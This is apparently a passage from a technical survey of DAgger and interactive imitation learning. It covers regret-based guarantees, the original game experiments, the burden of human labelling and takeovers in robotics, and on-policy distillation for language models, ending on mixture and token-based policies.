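The guarantee has two parts, the first of which converts the learner's error on its *own* states into a cost. For the rest of this argument, $\varepsilon$ is the probability of disagreeing with the expert, averaged over the states the learned policy reaches instead of the expert's states, which were used for behaviour cloning.

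Recoverability, written $u$, is the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the notation of the previous section,

$$Q(s,a) - Q\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big) \le u$$

for every action $a$ and every state $s$ that the learner reaches.

Let $J_k$ be the expected cost of a run in which the learner chooses the first $k$ actions and the expert chooses the rest. Then $J_0$ is the expert's cost and $J_T$ is the learner's. The runs behind $J_k$ and $J_{k-1}$ differ only in who acts at step $k$, after which the expert finishes both. If the two would choose the same action, nothing changes, and if not, the difference is at most $u$. Adding up the steps gives

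$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{k=1}^{T}\big(J_k - J_{k-1}\big) \le u\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Pr_{s_k\sim\hat\pi}\big[\hat\pi(s_k)\ne\pi^*(s_k)\big] = uT\varepsilon.$$

With $T = 100$, $u = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost is at most 0.2. For a clone with the same error rate on the expert's states, the quadratic bound is 10.

The argument needs a small change for steering angles, which a learner almost never matches exactly. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) assumes that the extra cost of an action is at most $u$ times its distance from the expert's action. The same sum then bounds the total extra cost by $uT$ times the average distance, so a steering error of 0.0001 adds very little to the bound.

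### Why DAgger keeps all the old data

The second part of the argument is to show that DAgger finds a policy with low error on the states it visits. This is difficult because those states change whenever the policy does. Ross and colleagues solved the problem with **online learning**, in which an algorithm chooses a policy in each round and then learns the loss it has suffered. The losses may change arbitrarily from round to round.

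Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the average loss of policy $\pi$ on the states collected in round $i$. The algorithm's *regret* is the gap between its own average loss and that of the best single policy in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps this gap below some $\gamma_N$ that tends to zero:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) - \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) \le \gamma_N .$$

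One such algorithm is *follow the leader*, which always picks the policy with the lowest total loss so far. Training on all the data collected so far does this. The lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025) explain that the policy changes less and less because each new batch is a shrinking fraction of the dataset.

Write $\varepsilon_N$ for the loss of the best single policy on all the data, which is the second term above. The best of DAgger's $N$ policies can't be worse than their average, so at least one of them has a loss of at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$ on its own states. (This leaves out a correction for the rounds in which the expert helped.) If the loss is at least as large as the 0-1 loss, the extra cost of that policy is at most

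$$uT(\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N).$$

For suitable losses, $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/N$. After on the order of $uT$ rounds, what remains is $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant.

A suitable loss is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, has such a loss. Deep networks do not, so the theorem motivates using DAgger with them but does not guarantee its performance. The theorem also assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds.

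### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point, and the game then puts it back in the middle. A human player supplied the correct joystick position for each game image. The learner used ridge regression to calculate the steering from the colours of a 25-by-19-pixel image, five times a second. Each iteration added one lap, or about 1,000 labels.

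Plain cloning stopped improving as the data grew, because the good laps were all similar and none showed how to return from the edge of the track. SMILe, with $\alpha = 0.1$, still fell about twice per lap after 20 iterations. DAgger almost never fell after 5 iterations and never fell after 15, and it steered more smoothly than SMILe. It used far fewer laps than the theory requires, a number that grows with $T^2$, where $T$ is about 1,000. The theory therefore explains the direction of the improvement much better than its speed. The test covered only the track on which the learner had trained.

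In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and calculate the exact consequences of its actions. The learner received only visible features from the last four images and some information about Mario's state and recent actions. It used four linear classifiers, one for each button.

The clone often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right next to an obstacle, and the clone did not learn to jump from there. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those states, and later policies learned to jump free.

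Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. When the learner had full control after the first round, DAgger's Mario travelled 2,980 units on average. When the expert chose each action in round $i$ with probability $\beta_i = 0.5^{\,i-1}$, the average was 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's occasional actions freed Mario when he was stuck, so the data contained fewer copies of the same position. Improvement was slower with $\beta_i = 0.9^{\,i-1}$. The expert still chose 14% of the actions in round 20, and performance was still rising when the experiment ended.

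SEARN was unstable on Mario when it replaced its whole policy in each iteration instead of mixing the new one in. This supports the idea that visiting the learner's own states isn't enough, and that keeping the old data also matters.

DAgger helped only a little on a third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% right. Adding the previous letter as an input, with the correct letter supplied during training, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. A wrong guess in this task changes only a small part of the next input, so errors did not compound much even without DAgger.

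### Can the expert label any state?

DAgger's expert must give a good answer in any state the learner reaches. According to *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), at least in robotics, the expert was usually another algorithm because relabelling every sample would be too much work for a person. Gao and colleagues point out that adding data helps only if the corrections are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

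Language models suit this requirement well, because a larger model can label any point in a smaller model's work. Li, Qiang and colleagues (*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, 2026) trained small models to fix real software bugs over many turns of searching, editing and testing. Either the student or a larger teacher model acted at each turn, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The teacher also labelled every turn, and the student trained on these labels with log loss.

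On the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, a student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% of the tasks and one with 8 billion solved 29.8%, which were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points above the best alternative that Li and colleagues trained. That alternative also learned from the student's own runs, so training on the states the student visits can't fully explain the gain. Li and colleagues attribute part of it to the teacher's turns, which keep early runs from failing before they reach anything worth learning. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, the advantage was only one task for the smaller model and three for the larger.

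An expert's confident answer may also fail to help if it relies on something the learner can't see, as in the two-door example.

### Can the expert recover from the learner's mistakes?

Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walk across a flat field with a walk along a mountain ridge. The walker may misstep equally often on both, but $u$ is much larger on the ridge than in the field, where it is small. In the worst case $u$ is as large as $T$, and $uT\varepsilon$ is then no better than $T^2\varepsilon$.

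*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) shows the effect in three small tasks. In each, one state has cost 0, every other state has cost 1 per step, and the expert never leaves the zero-cost state. In the first task, a single correct action leads back to that state. A clone can have an extra cost on the order of $T^2\varepsilon$ because the recordings never show this action. DAgger learns it by querying the expert, which reduces the extra cost to the order of $T\varepsilon$. In the second task, the way back takes $k$ steps, and DAgger's extra cost is on the order of $kT\varepsilon$. With $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $k = 5$, that is 0.5, compared with 10 for the clone. In the third task, there is no way back, and any method can have an extra cost on the order of $T^2\varepsilon$.

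The ridge also shows how a learner can do worse by following correct labels. Suppose the expert walks along the ridge at zero cost, and a detour through the valley has a total cost of 2. A learner that falls with probability 0.001 per step, and then incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining step, has an expected cost of about 4.9 on a ridge of 100 steps, so it would do better to take the valley. But the expert never falls, so its labels always point along the ridge, and DAgger keeps training the learner to go that way.

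### Can the policy fit the labels?

The guarantee contains $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the best available policy on all the data. More rounds reduce the regret but not this error. If a linear policy can't represent what the expert does near the edge of the road, thousands of labels from the edge won't change that and may worsen the policy's fit in the middle.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, tested this by shrinking the learner's network. The experts were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, trained on four simple control tasks. The learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger both did well at full width and got worse as the network shrank. DAgger learners that were too small still did poorly after ten rounds of queries.

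DAgger struggles partly because it copies choices that make no difference. Viano and colleagues built an artificial task in which many actions are equally good, so the number of optimal policies doubles with every added state. The expert follows one of these policies, and DAgger slowly learned the expert's arbitrary choices state by state. A method called OVI, which also queries the expert but learns how good each action is, matched the expert's performance with far fewer samples, though it did not act like the expert at all.

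### Are the labels consistent?

In that artificial task, the expert's choices were arbitrary, but it always made the same choice in the same state. Regression does worse if the expert's answer for a given state changes each time the learner asks.

In the earlier obstacle example, the vehicle hits the obstacle with any steering value from −0.5 to 0.5, and the expert steers −1 or +1 with equal probability from the centre line. The regression policy steers 0 there, so the vehicle stays on the centre line and DAgger collects more labels there. Half of these labels are −1 and half are +1, so their average is still 0 and the policy still steers into the obstacle.

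The extra labels can do harm. With one label at the centre, a flexible regressor would copy it and get round the obstacle. With ten, it would predict their average, which clears the obstacle only about 11% of the time, and with a hundred the average practically never does.

Slightly off the centre line, the labels are consistent, always +1 on the right and −1 on the left. A policy that fits all the labels must therefore output 0 at the centre and close to ±1 a short distance to either side. To clear the obstacle from an offset of one centimetre, its output must change by 0.5 within that centimetre, an average slope of 50 per metre. For an offset of one millimetre, the slope is 500 per metre. Many networks will smooth over such a jump, and a policy that does fit it will also react sharply to small errors in the measured offset.

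A gentler slope can be enough if the vehicle has enough steps before it reaches the obstacle. For example, if the policy's slope is 5 per metre and full steering of 1 moves the vehicle 10 centimetres sideways per step, then from one centimetre right of centre the policy steers 0.05 to the right, and the offset grows by 50% each step. With six steps, the offset reaches about 11 centimetres and the policy steers 0.57, which clears the obstacle. With only three, the offset reaches 3.4 centimetres, the policy steers 0.17, and the vehicle crashes.

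DAgger's queries help in the first of these cases. The expert leaves the centre line early, so its recordings contain little data on a vehicle that is close to the obstacle and only slightly off centre. The learner reaches that position, and the expert can say which way to turn. The queries don't help if the vehicle stays exactly on the centre line, if it must commit at the last moment, or if the learner's observation doesn't include the offset.

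A classifier trained on the same labels would do better. It would choose a side at random on the first step, and the consistent labels off the centre line would then keep it on that side. So DAgger can also stop a policy without memory from switching back and forth, as it otherwise might, provided the policy can represent both options.

The other solution is to make the labels agree. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* describes MEGA-DAgger, a variant that takes corrections from several imperfect experts and uses a filter to resolve contradictions and remove unsafe demonstrations. In the obstacle example, always keeping the label +1 would be enough. The learner would then lose one of the two routes, which matters only if someone needs it to use both.

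None of this contradicts the theorem. With split labels, $\varepsilon_N$ can't fall to zero, for the same reason that a perfect copy of a random expert still sometimes disagrees with it. The bound $uT\varepsilon_N$ still holds, but it is a poor guide to whether the vehicle crashes.

### When queries cannot improve on cloning

Even if the expert is deterministic and the policy class contains it, querying the expert may not help in the worst case. Suppose that one run in $n$ starts at a junction where a wrong turn costs 1 at each of the $T$ steps. After $n$ training runs, there is about a 37% chance that the learner has never seen the junction. In that case, it could not have asked which way to turn, because it can query the expert only about states it reaches. If it has to guess between two roads, its expected cost rises by about $0.18\,T/n$ overall.

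The lower bound in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* comes from problems where a wrong action leads to a permanently bad state. At each of $T$ steps, the learner can meet an unfamiliar state with probability on the order of $|\mathcal S|/n$, and then lose up to $T$. This gives a bound on the order of $|\mathcal S|T^2/n$, whether or not the learner can query the expert, and behaviour cloning already achieves it. The paper also points out that the 2010 example behind the quadratic bound is weaker evidence than it seems. Behaviour cloning would solve that task perfectly after a single demonstration, because the example assumes a given error rate rather than a given amount of data.

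Foster and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for learners that share parameters across steps. If the expert is deterministic and data is measured by the number of runs the expert labels, no algorithm that queries the expert can improve on their linear bound for log-loss cloning in the worst case. Much of DAgger's original theoretical advantage therefore came from comparing it with a pessimistic analysis of cloning.

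### When they do help

The first of these bounds relies heavily on the permanently bad state. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues removed that state in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* by assuming recoverability. A learner with queries then achieves an extra cost on the order of $u|\mathcal S|T/n$, while any learner that has only demonstrations can still have an extra cost on the order of $|\mathcal S|T^2/n$. For $T = 100$ and $u = 2$, the ratio of these two expressions is 50. However, the result applies to learners that keep a separate record for each state and step, which practical policies don't do.

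Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, found a more general advantage by counting labels instead of runs. Their variant of DAgger, called STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one random state from the run, asks for one label and updates. For a deterministic expert inside the policy class, its extra cost after $M$ labels is on the order of

$$\frac{uT\ln|\Pi|}{M}, \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{T^2\ln|\Pi|}{M}$$

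for cloning with the same number of labels. The ratio is $T/u$. If an interactive label costs $C$ times as much as a recorded one, STAGGER has the better guarantee as long as $C$ is well below $T/u$.

The measured advantage was more modest. On four simulated robots with $T = 1{,}000$, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. For the walking robot, Li and Zhang suggest that querying would still be worthwhile if each query cost three times as much as a recorded label. The experts were trained networks, and STAGGER needs a full run for every label, which is fine in a simulator but much less attractive on a real road.

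Queries can also help if the expert has information that the learner could work out over time. Swamy and colleagues proved that a learner with memory, trained on its own runs, can eventually match such an expert's average performance, provided that the learner can identify the hidden information from what it observes and that early mistakes are recoverable. The lever game satisfies both conditions.

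Viano and colleagues give another reason to query the expert that has little to do with task length. Suppose the learner can represent how good each action is but not the expert's full policy. They proved that learning from recordings alone can then take a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states, even if the task has just two steps and the learner has only two candidate value functions. A learner that picks good actions other than the expert's ends up in states that the recordings don't cover, and it has to ask the expert about them. The number of queries OVI needs depends on the set of value functions and not on the number of states. Under its guarantee, however, that number can grow with the fifth power of $T$, before allowing for the scale of the rewards. A variant, OVI+, lowers this to the third power, and Viano and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on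 $T$ can be reduced further.

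## The human effort that repeated correction demands

Most of the DAgger experiments described so far used a program or a trained network as the expert, which can label any number of states instantly. Labeling is much harder for people. In DAgger's simplest form, the learner controls the machine while the person keeps giving commands that the machine doesn't carry out. The person can't feel whether a command was too strong, reacts late to whatever the learner does, and has to let the learner get into trouble so that there is something to correct.

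### Labelling a drone's flight

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) met all of these problems in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, when they used DAgger to train a small drone to fly through a forest. The drone weighed 420 grams and had a single forward-facing camera. It flew at a fixed speed and height, and a linear policy used features of the camera image to set its sideways velocity. In the first of three rounds, a pilot flew the drone normally. In the other two, the learned policy flew it, and the pilot moved a joystick to show what the drone should have done.

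The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but not how sharply. Because the drone did not respond to the joystick, the pilot often turned too hard, and a policy that copied these commands would do the same. The researchers therefore drew a line on the camera image that moved with the joystick and showed roughly where the command would take the drone.

The pilot's reaction delay was harder to deal with. The drone received about ten commands a second and flew at up to 1.5 metres per second. If a pilot needs half a second to respond to a sudden turn, about five camera images get labels meant for earlier ones, and the drone has moved up to 75 centimetres. The researchers let the pilot label a recording played at a third of its real speed. This reduces that distance to 25 centimetres, but each minute of flight takes three minutes to label.

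The pilot could also take over or force a landing to prevent crashes, so the data left out some of the worst states the policy would have reached. The researchers argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the region where the pilot lets it fly.

Indoors, among plastic trees, the pilot no longer had to intervene after three rounds. The outdoor results were more mixed.

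| Test area | Training flight | Drone's average distance per failure | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park, one tree per 12 × 12 m | 1 km | about 50 m | over 220 m, no trees hit |
| Forest, one tree per 3 × 3 m | 1.2 km | about 40 m | about 80 m per failure |

The policies improved over the three rounds, though in the dense forest the second round's policy was slightly worse than the first's. Each round added more data as well as corrections, so the results don't show how much the corrections contributed.

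Some of the failures would have happened even with more labels. Of the failures in the park, 29% came from the camera's narrow view. The drone would turn away from one tree, see another, and swerve back into the first, which was no longer in view. Another 32% involved branches and leaves that were hard to see in the images. Not counting these two kinds of failure, the drone averaged about 120 metres per failure in both areas.

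### Demonstrating compared with labelling

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested whether labelling the robot's runs was worth the effort in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. Ten students at the University of California, Berkeley taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. A run succeeded if the centre of at least one object ended up 10 centimetres or more from all the others.

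Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. The student then gave 40 more demonstrations to train one policy, and labelled 40 of the robot's own runs, in two rounds of 20, to train another. The order of these two tasks varied between students. To label a run, students watched it at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved. Both policies were deep networks, tested from 30 new starting positions. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40%.

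One likely reason is that the robot's own runs were harder to learn from. They took the arm to places where it had to back up or change direction quickly, which the students rarely did when they controlled it themselves. On held-out data, the error in the arm's extension averaged 3.4 millimetres for the policies trained on labels and 2.1 millimetres for the others.

The labels were also poor records of what people would do. Five of the students steered the arm through five runs each, then tried to reproduce their own commands with the labelling tool. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension. The learner played no part in this check, so its mistakes can't explain the mismatch. The students demonstrated with a game controller but labelled with a mouse, whereas the drone's pilot used a joystick throughout, so the change of device may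 explain part of the mismatch.

In 100 random grid worlds with a perfect simulated expert, labelling the learner's states worked better than collecting more demonstrations when the policy was a linear classifier. The two did equally well with deep decision trees, which could represent the expert. A person who trains an expressive network may therefore take on the difficulties of labelling for little benefit.

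### Three rules for when the human acts

Later methods let the human take control for a while instead of labelling every step. The human's commands then move the machine, so the human gets the feedback that was missing during labelling. The methods differ mainly in what determines when the human should take control.

**SafeDAgger** uses a second network to predict whether the learner's action would differ too much from the expert's. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, applied this to steering on a scale from −1 to 1. The expert takes over when the network predicts that

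$$\lVert\hat\pi(o)-\pi^*(o)\rVert^2 > 0.0025,$$

which is a steering difference of more than 0.05. Only observations that meet this condition get labels. The network learns from earlier expert data, so the prediction itself requires no query.

In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger used 70,000 labels over three rounds, while DAgger collected up to 390,000 observations in each round, all of which would need labels in the standard version. However, Zhang and Cho trained the DAgger policy on random samples of the same size as SafeDAgger's data, so their comparison mainly shows that SafeDAgger picked more useful observations. After three rounds, SafeDAgger's policy drove the test tracks perfectly and had improved much faster than DAgger's. The expert was a program, so the experiment provides little evidence about human effort.

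Disagreement with the expert is also an imperfect sign of danger. In the earlier obstacle example, a learner that always steers +1 is safe, but it differs from the expert by 2 half the time, which is far above the threshold.

In **HG-DAgger**, a human watches the learner, takes over when it seems to be getting into danger and hands back control once it is safe. The learner trains only on the initial demonstrations and the human's actions during these takeovers. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) tested the method on a task where a car had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. Each learner started from 10,000 expert labels and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds.

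In simulation, HG-DAgger's policies left the road and hit other vehicles less often than DAgger's for the same number of labels. DAgger's performance became unstable in later rounds, when the learner controlled the car more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human driver's labels got worse as the car responded less to the wheel. They also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. Over about a kilometre of driving, the cloned policy left the road six times, DAgger's once and HG-DAgger's never, but this is too little driving to show a reliable difference.

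HG-DAgger requires someone to watch the whole time and react quickly. ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead calls the human when a state is unfamiliar or risky. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains several policies on different samples of the data and calculates how much their actions vary. To measure risk, it estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state. The risk estimate requires a signal that shows when the task is complete, which ordinary imitation learning does not need.

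The user chooses a budget for human interventions, such as 1% of time steps, and the algorithm sets its thresholds so that about 1% of the states the robot has visited count as unfamiliar and about 1% as risky. The robot regains control once its proposed action is close to the human's and its estimated risk is below the median. The budget therefore limits how often the human has to step in, but not how long each intervention lasts.

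Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated task in which a robot picks up a ring and places it over a peg. They gave the cloned policy extra demonstrations containing about as many actions as the human supplied to the interactive methods. The table gives training averages per successful episode and the final policy's success rate without human help.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Success without help |
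|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | none | none | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

For a similar number of human actions, HG-DAgger more than doubled the success rate of cloning. ThriftyDAgger did better still and interrupted the human less often, but each interruption lasted much longer. Hoque and colleagues measure the human's burden as

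$$B = C\,(L + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of interventions, $I$ is the number of human actions in each, and $L$ is the time lost in switching between tasks, measured in steps. With the averages in the table, the burden is about $1.49L + 20.3$ for HG-DAgger and $0.88L + 43.6$ for ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger is therefore less work only if a switch costs more than about 38 steps. The formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is a large part of the work in HG-DAgger.

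Having to watch the robots matters more when one person supervises several of them. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With ThriftyDAgger they made 7.9 interventions on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks, compared with 10.6 interventions and 5.1 tasks with HG-DAgger. Between ThriftyDAgger's requests, the participants had time to play a card-matching game.

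### What takeover data leaves out

Suppose a car starts to drift at step 50 of a 100-step run, and the human takes over from step 60 to step 80. DAgger would record 100 expert labels, one for each state. HG-DAgger would record only about 20, and after the first few, they come from states that the human's driving produced. The ten steps of drift get no labels, even though the best correction may have been a small turn at step 50.

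DAgger's guarantee no longer applies with takeover data, because the bound $uT\varepsilon$ uses the learner's error averaged over *all* the states it reaches, and takeover data can't measure this error in states where the human chose not to take over. The policy may fit every recorded takeover and still make frequent mistakes elsewhere. If the human judges well when to intervene, those mistakes are mostly harmless, but the theorem does not cover that judgement.

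Zhang and Cho argue that SafeDAgger keeps much of the guarantee if the disagreement threshold gradually rises until the learner always drives. But SafeDAgger labels only the states where disagreement exceeds the threshold, so at that point it would collect no labels. The learner would visit the states that DAgger's theorem requires, but the expert would not label them.

The steps before a takeover can still be useful. *OopsieRecover* (2026) describes a method for correcting large robot policies that keeps the last few steps before the takeover as evidence of the behaviour that prompted the human to step in. The human also describes the correction. However, the saved steps don't include the action the human would have taken at each one.

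### Recording recoveries in advance

The human can avoid both labelling and watching if the demonstrations already include recoveries. **DART** (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) adds noise to the human's commands during a demonstration, so the human has to correct the errors it causes. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) chose the noise to resemble the mistakes a trained policy would make.

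They start with ordinary demonstrations and train a first policy $\hat\pi$. Its errors on held-out demonstrations give the covariance matrix

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}\right].$$

In the next demonstrations, the human's commands have Gaussian noise added with this covariance, multiplied by a chosen factor. If the policy's errors are five times as large in steering as in throttle, the noise is also five times as large in steering. A factor above 1 allows for the larger errors the policy is likely to make once it leaves the expert's usual path. The policy then trains on all the demonstrations, with the human's intended commands as labels.

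Four people used DART to teach a mobile robot to push food packages aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more at each noise level. Policies trained without noise succeeded 49% of the time. Success rose to 79% with noise at three times the estimated covariance, but was 72% at six times, perhaps because stronger noise made it harder to demonstrate well. Every policy was trained on 40 demonstrations, so the improvement did not come from extra data. The experiment did not include DAgger or takeovers, so it doesn't show which approach makes better use of a person's time.

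In simulation, where the experts were trained networks, DART matched DAgger on four walking and running tasks. It also kept the robot performing well during data collection. On a simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert.

The evidence that the noise needs such careful tuning is weaker. Laskey and colleagues found that equal noise in every direction worked badly, but they fixed its variance at 1 rather than adjusting it to the task. In the later experiments by Zhang and colleagues described above, simple noise sometimes beat DART. Both kinds of noise also produce only certain mistakes. Small disturbances can lead the human to demonstrate how to steady a slipping bottle, but they are unlikely to make the human reach for the wrong bottle and demonstrate how to recover.

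### Takeovers for large robot policies

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies takeovers to a much larger policy, which has about 300 million parameters and controls two robot arms. The policy first learned from full demonstrations. A human then watched it work and took over when failure seemed imminent. The human returned the robot to a familiar position, such as holding a hanger above a shirt, and then completed the current step of the task. The run ended after that step, because any later states would have depended on a mixture of the human's actions and the policy's.

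Moving the robot backwards teaches the policy to try again, though it is not the quickest way to finish the task. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the robot can undo every failure, it will succeed within four attempts about 94% of the time. Returning to a familiar position is also often easier to learn than the delicate step that failed. Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. In a sample from DROID, a widely used robot dataset, only 3.7% of episodes included one.

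With five hours of training data, Hu and colleagues' policy hung up a shirt in 78% of 60 trials. Another laboratory's policy had reached 75% on a similar task after about 89 hours of demonstrations. The robots and setups differed, so the most reliable comparison comes from Hu and colleagues' own laboratory, where their method needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations. It also did better than HG-DAgger-style takeovers. The data budget excluded successful runs that the human only watched, so these figures understate the total human effort.

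Policies from later rounds recovered and succeeded more often. This fits the idea that retrying helps, but those policies had also trained on more data.

The company Physical Intelligence combined human takeovers with reinforcement learning. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) began with a model that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements, already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each new task, the robot practised on its own, a human took over in some of the runs, and people labelled each run as a success or failure.

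A second network learned from these runs to predict how many steps remained before success. Each action in the training data was then labeled positive or negative, depending on whether it improved the robot's prospects by more than a set amount. Human corrections were always labeled positive. The policy trained on all the actions and their labels, and at test time it received the positive label as an input.

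This training more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. In a longer trial, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The gains came from the whole method, so they don't show what the takeovers alone contributed.

Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone would have been enough. A human taking over disrupts the robot's run, the quality of human corrections varies, and corrections do little to make a robot faster. The team used takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot useful actions it would not have found by itself. *ConRFT* (2025) gives takeovers a similar role in reinforcement learning, where a human steps in when the robot collides with something, uses too much force or gets stuck.

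### When the teacher is a model

Repeated correction takes much less human effort if the expert is another model. In *GuideWalk* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy learned through DAgger from a teacher policy that could label every state the student reached. The version used for language models, **on-policy distillation**, is even more convenient.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In the off-policy form, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, which is behaviour cloning. As *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out, the student's errors can then accumulate. In the on-policy form, the student writes the text and the teacher gives its own probabilities for every next token, which is a word or part of a word. The student minimises

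$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\Big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t),\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\Big)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far and $D$ measures the mismatch between the two distributions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces one version of this approach to Generalized Knowledge Distillation, a 2024 method by Agarwal and colleagues.

Using a model as the teacher removes most of the demands that DAgger places on a human expert. The model doesn't tire, react late or need feedback from a joystick. The student can usually fail without damaging anything, at least when it only writes text or works in a simulated environment. The remaining burden is the computation to run both models.

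The labels also contain more information, because a single answer from a model can include its exact probabilities instead of one sampled action. Foster and colleagues' worst-case result on querying a random expert assumes sampled actions, so it doesn't apply when the labels give exact probabilities.

The teacher's probabilities can still be poor guidance for long tasks. Drift can't fully explain why training on them goes wrong, although a common explanation is that the student drifts into states the teacher can't handle. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) took states from late in the student's runs, where the untrained student disagreed most with the teacher, and let the teacher act from there. In every environment, the teacher did better than the student had done from the same states, so it could still act usefully in them.

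Some methods therefore bring back takeovers. In *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026), the teacher briefly takes over from the student where the two models disagree most, and the method then checks whether the student's later actions move closer to what the teacher prefers. The method improved results on three benchmarks, which cover simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments.

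*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues against labelling every step, because it may become clear only later whether an action was right, and because the teacher also makes mistakes. In the paper's method, the teacher corrects the student's first error and the student then continues by itself.

Another response is to check the result of the whole run. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the teacher's probabilities only when they agree with a separate check of whether the student's answer was good. Without this condition, a student can learn the teacher's bad habits, or lose a correct method because the teacher would have used a different one.

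## Policies that output a distribution of actions

A regression policy will still average two good actions however many more demonstrations or expert corrections it gets. A more direct remedy is a generative policy, which learns a distribution of actions and samples from it. Families of generative policies differ in how the network represents the distribution and how difficult they are to train and sample from.

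The earlier obstacle example is a useful test for all of these policies. The observation is always the same, the expert steers −1 or +1 equally often, and any steering value from −0.5 to 0.5 hits the obstacle.

### Mixtures and tokens

Bishop's mixture density network outputs the weights $w_k$, centres $\mu_k$ and widths $\sigma_k$ of $K$ bell curves. The probability density of an action is

$$\pi(a\mid o) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(o)\,\mathcal N\big(a;\,\mu_k(o),\sigma_k^2(o)\big),$$

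and the network trains on log loss. With $K=2$, it can place one narrow curve at −1 and another at +1, each with a weight of 0.5. To act, the policy picks a curve at random according to the weights and samples from it.

The designer has to choose $K$ in advance, and training can fail badly. In a simulated block-pushing task, Florence and colleagues found that a mixture network succeeded 100% of the time when it received the block's position as numbers, but only 10% of the time when it received camera images. Regression succeeded 87% of the time with the same images.

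Another approach is to divide each control into a list of values and train a classifier. This quickly produces too many combinations, as with the 4.8 million possible actions of a seven-joint arm with nine values per joint. Language models avoid the same problem by predicting one token at a time, and a policy can do this with the numbers that make up an action:

$$\pi(a^1,\dots,a^d\mid o) = \prod_{j=1}^{d}\pi\big(a^j \mid o, a^1,\dots,a^{j-1}\big).$$

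The arm then needs seven predictions of nine probabilities each, and each prediction has to take the earlier ones into account. For example, if the arm can get round an object by moving either one unit to the right or one unit forward, a policy that chose the two movements independently would make both or neither half the time.

Rounding each control to one of 256 values between −1 and 1 still introduces an error of up to about 0.004. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways to make tokens, such as compressing a whole sequence of actions first or learning a codebook of typical sequences. These also trade precision for a shorter list of choices. The Behavior Transformer, an earlier method, recovers some of the precision by adding a continuous correction to the value it chooses.

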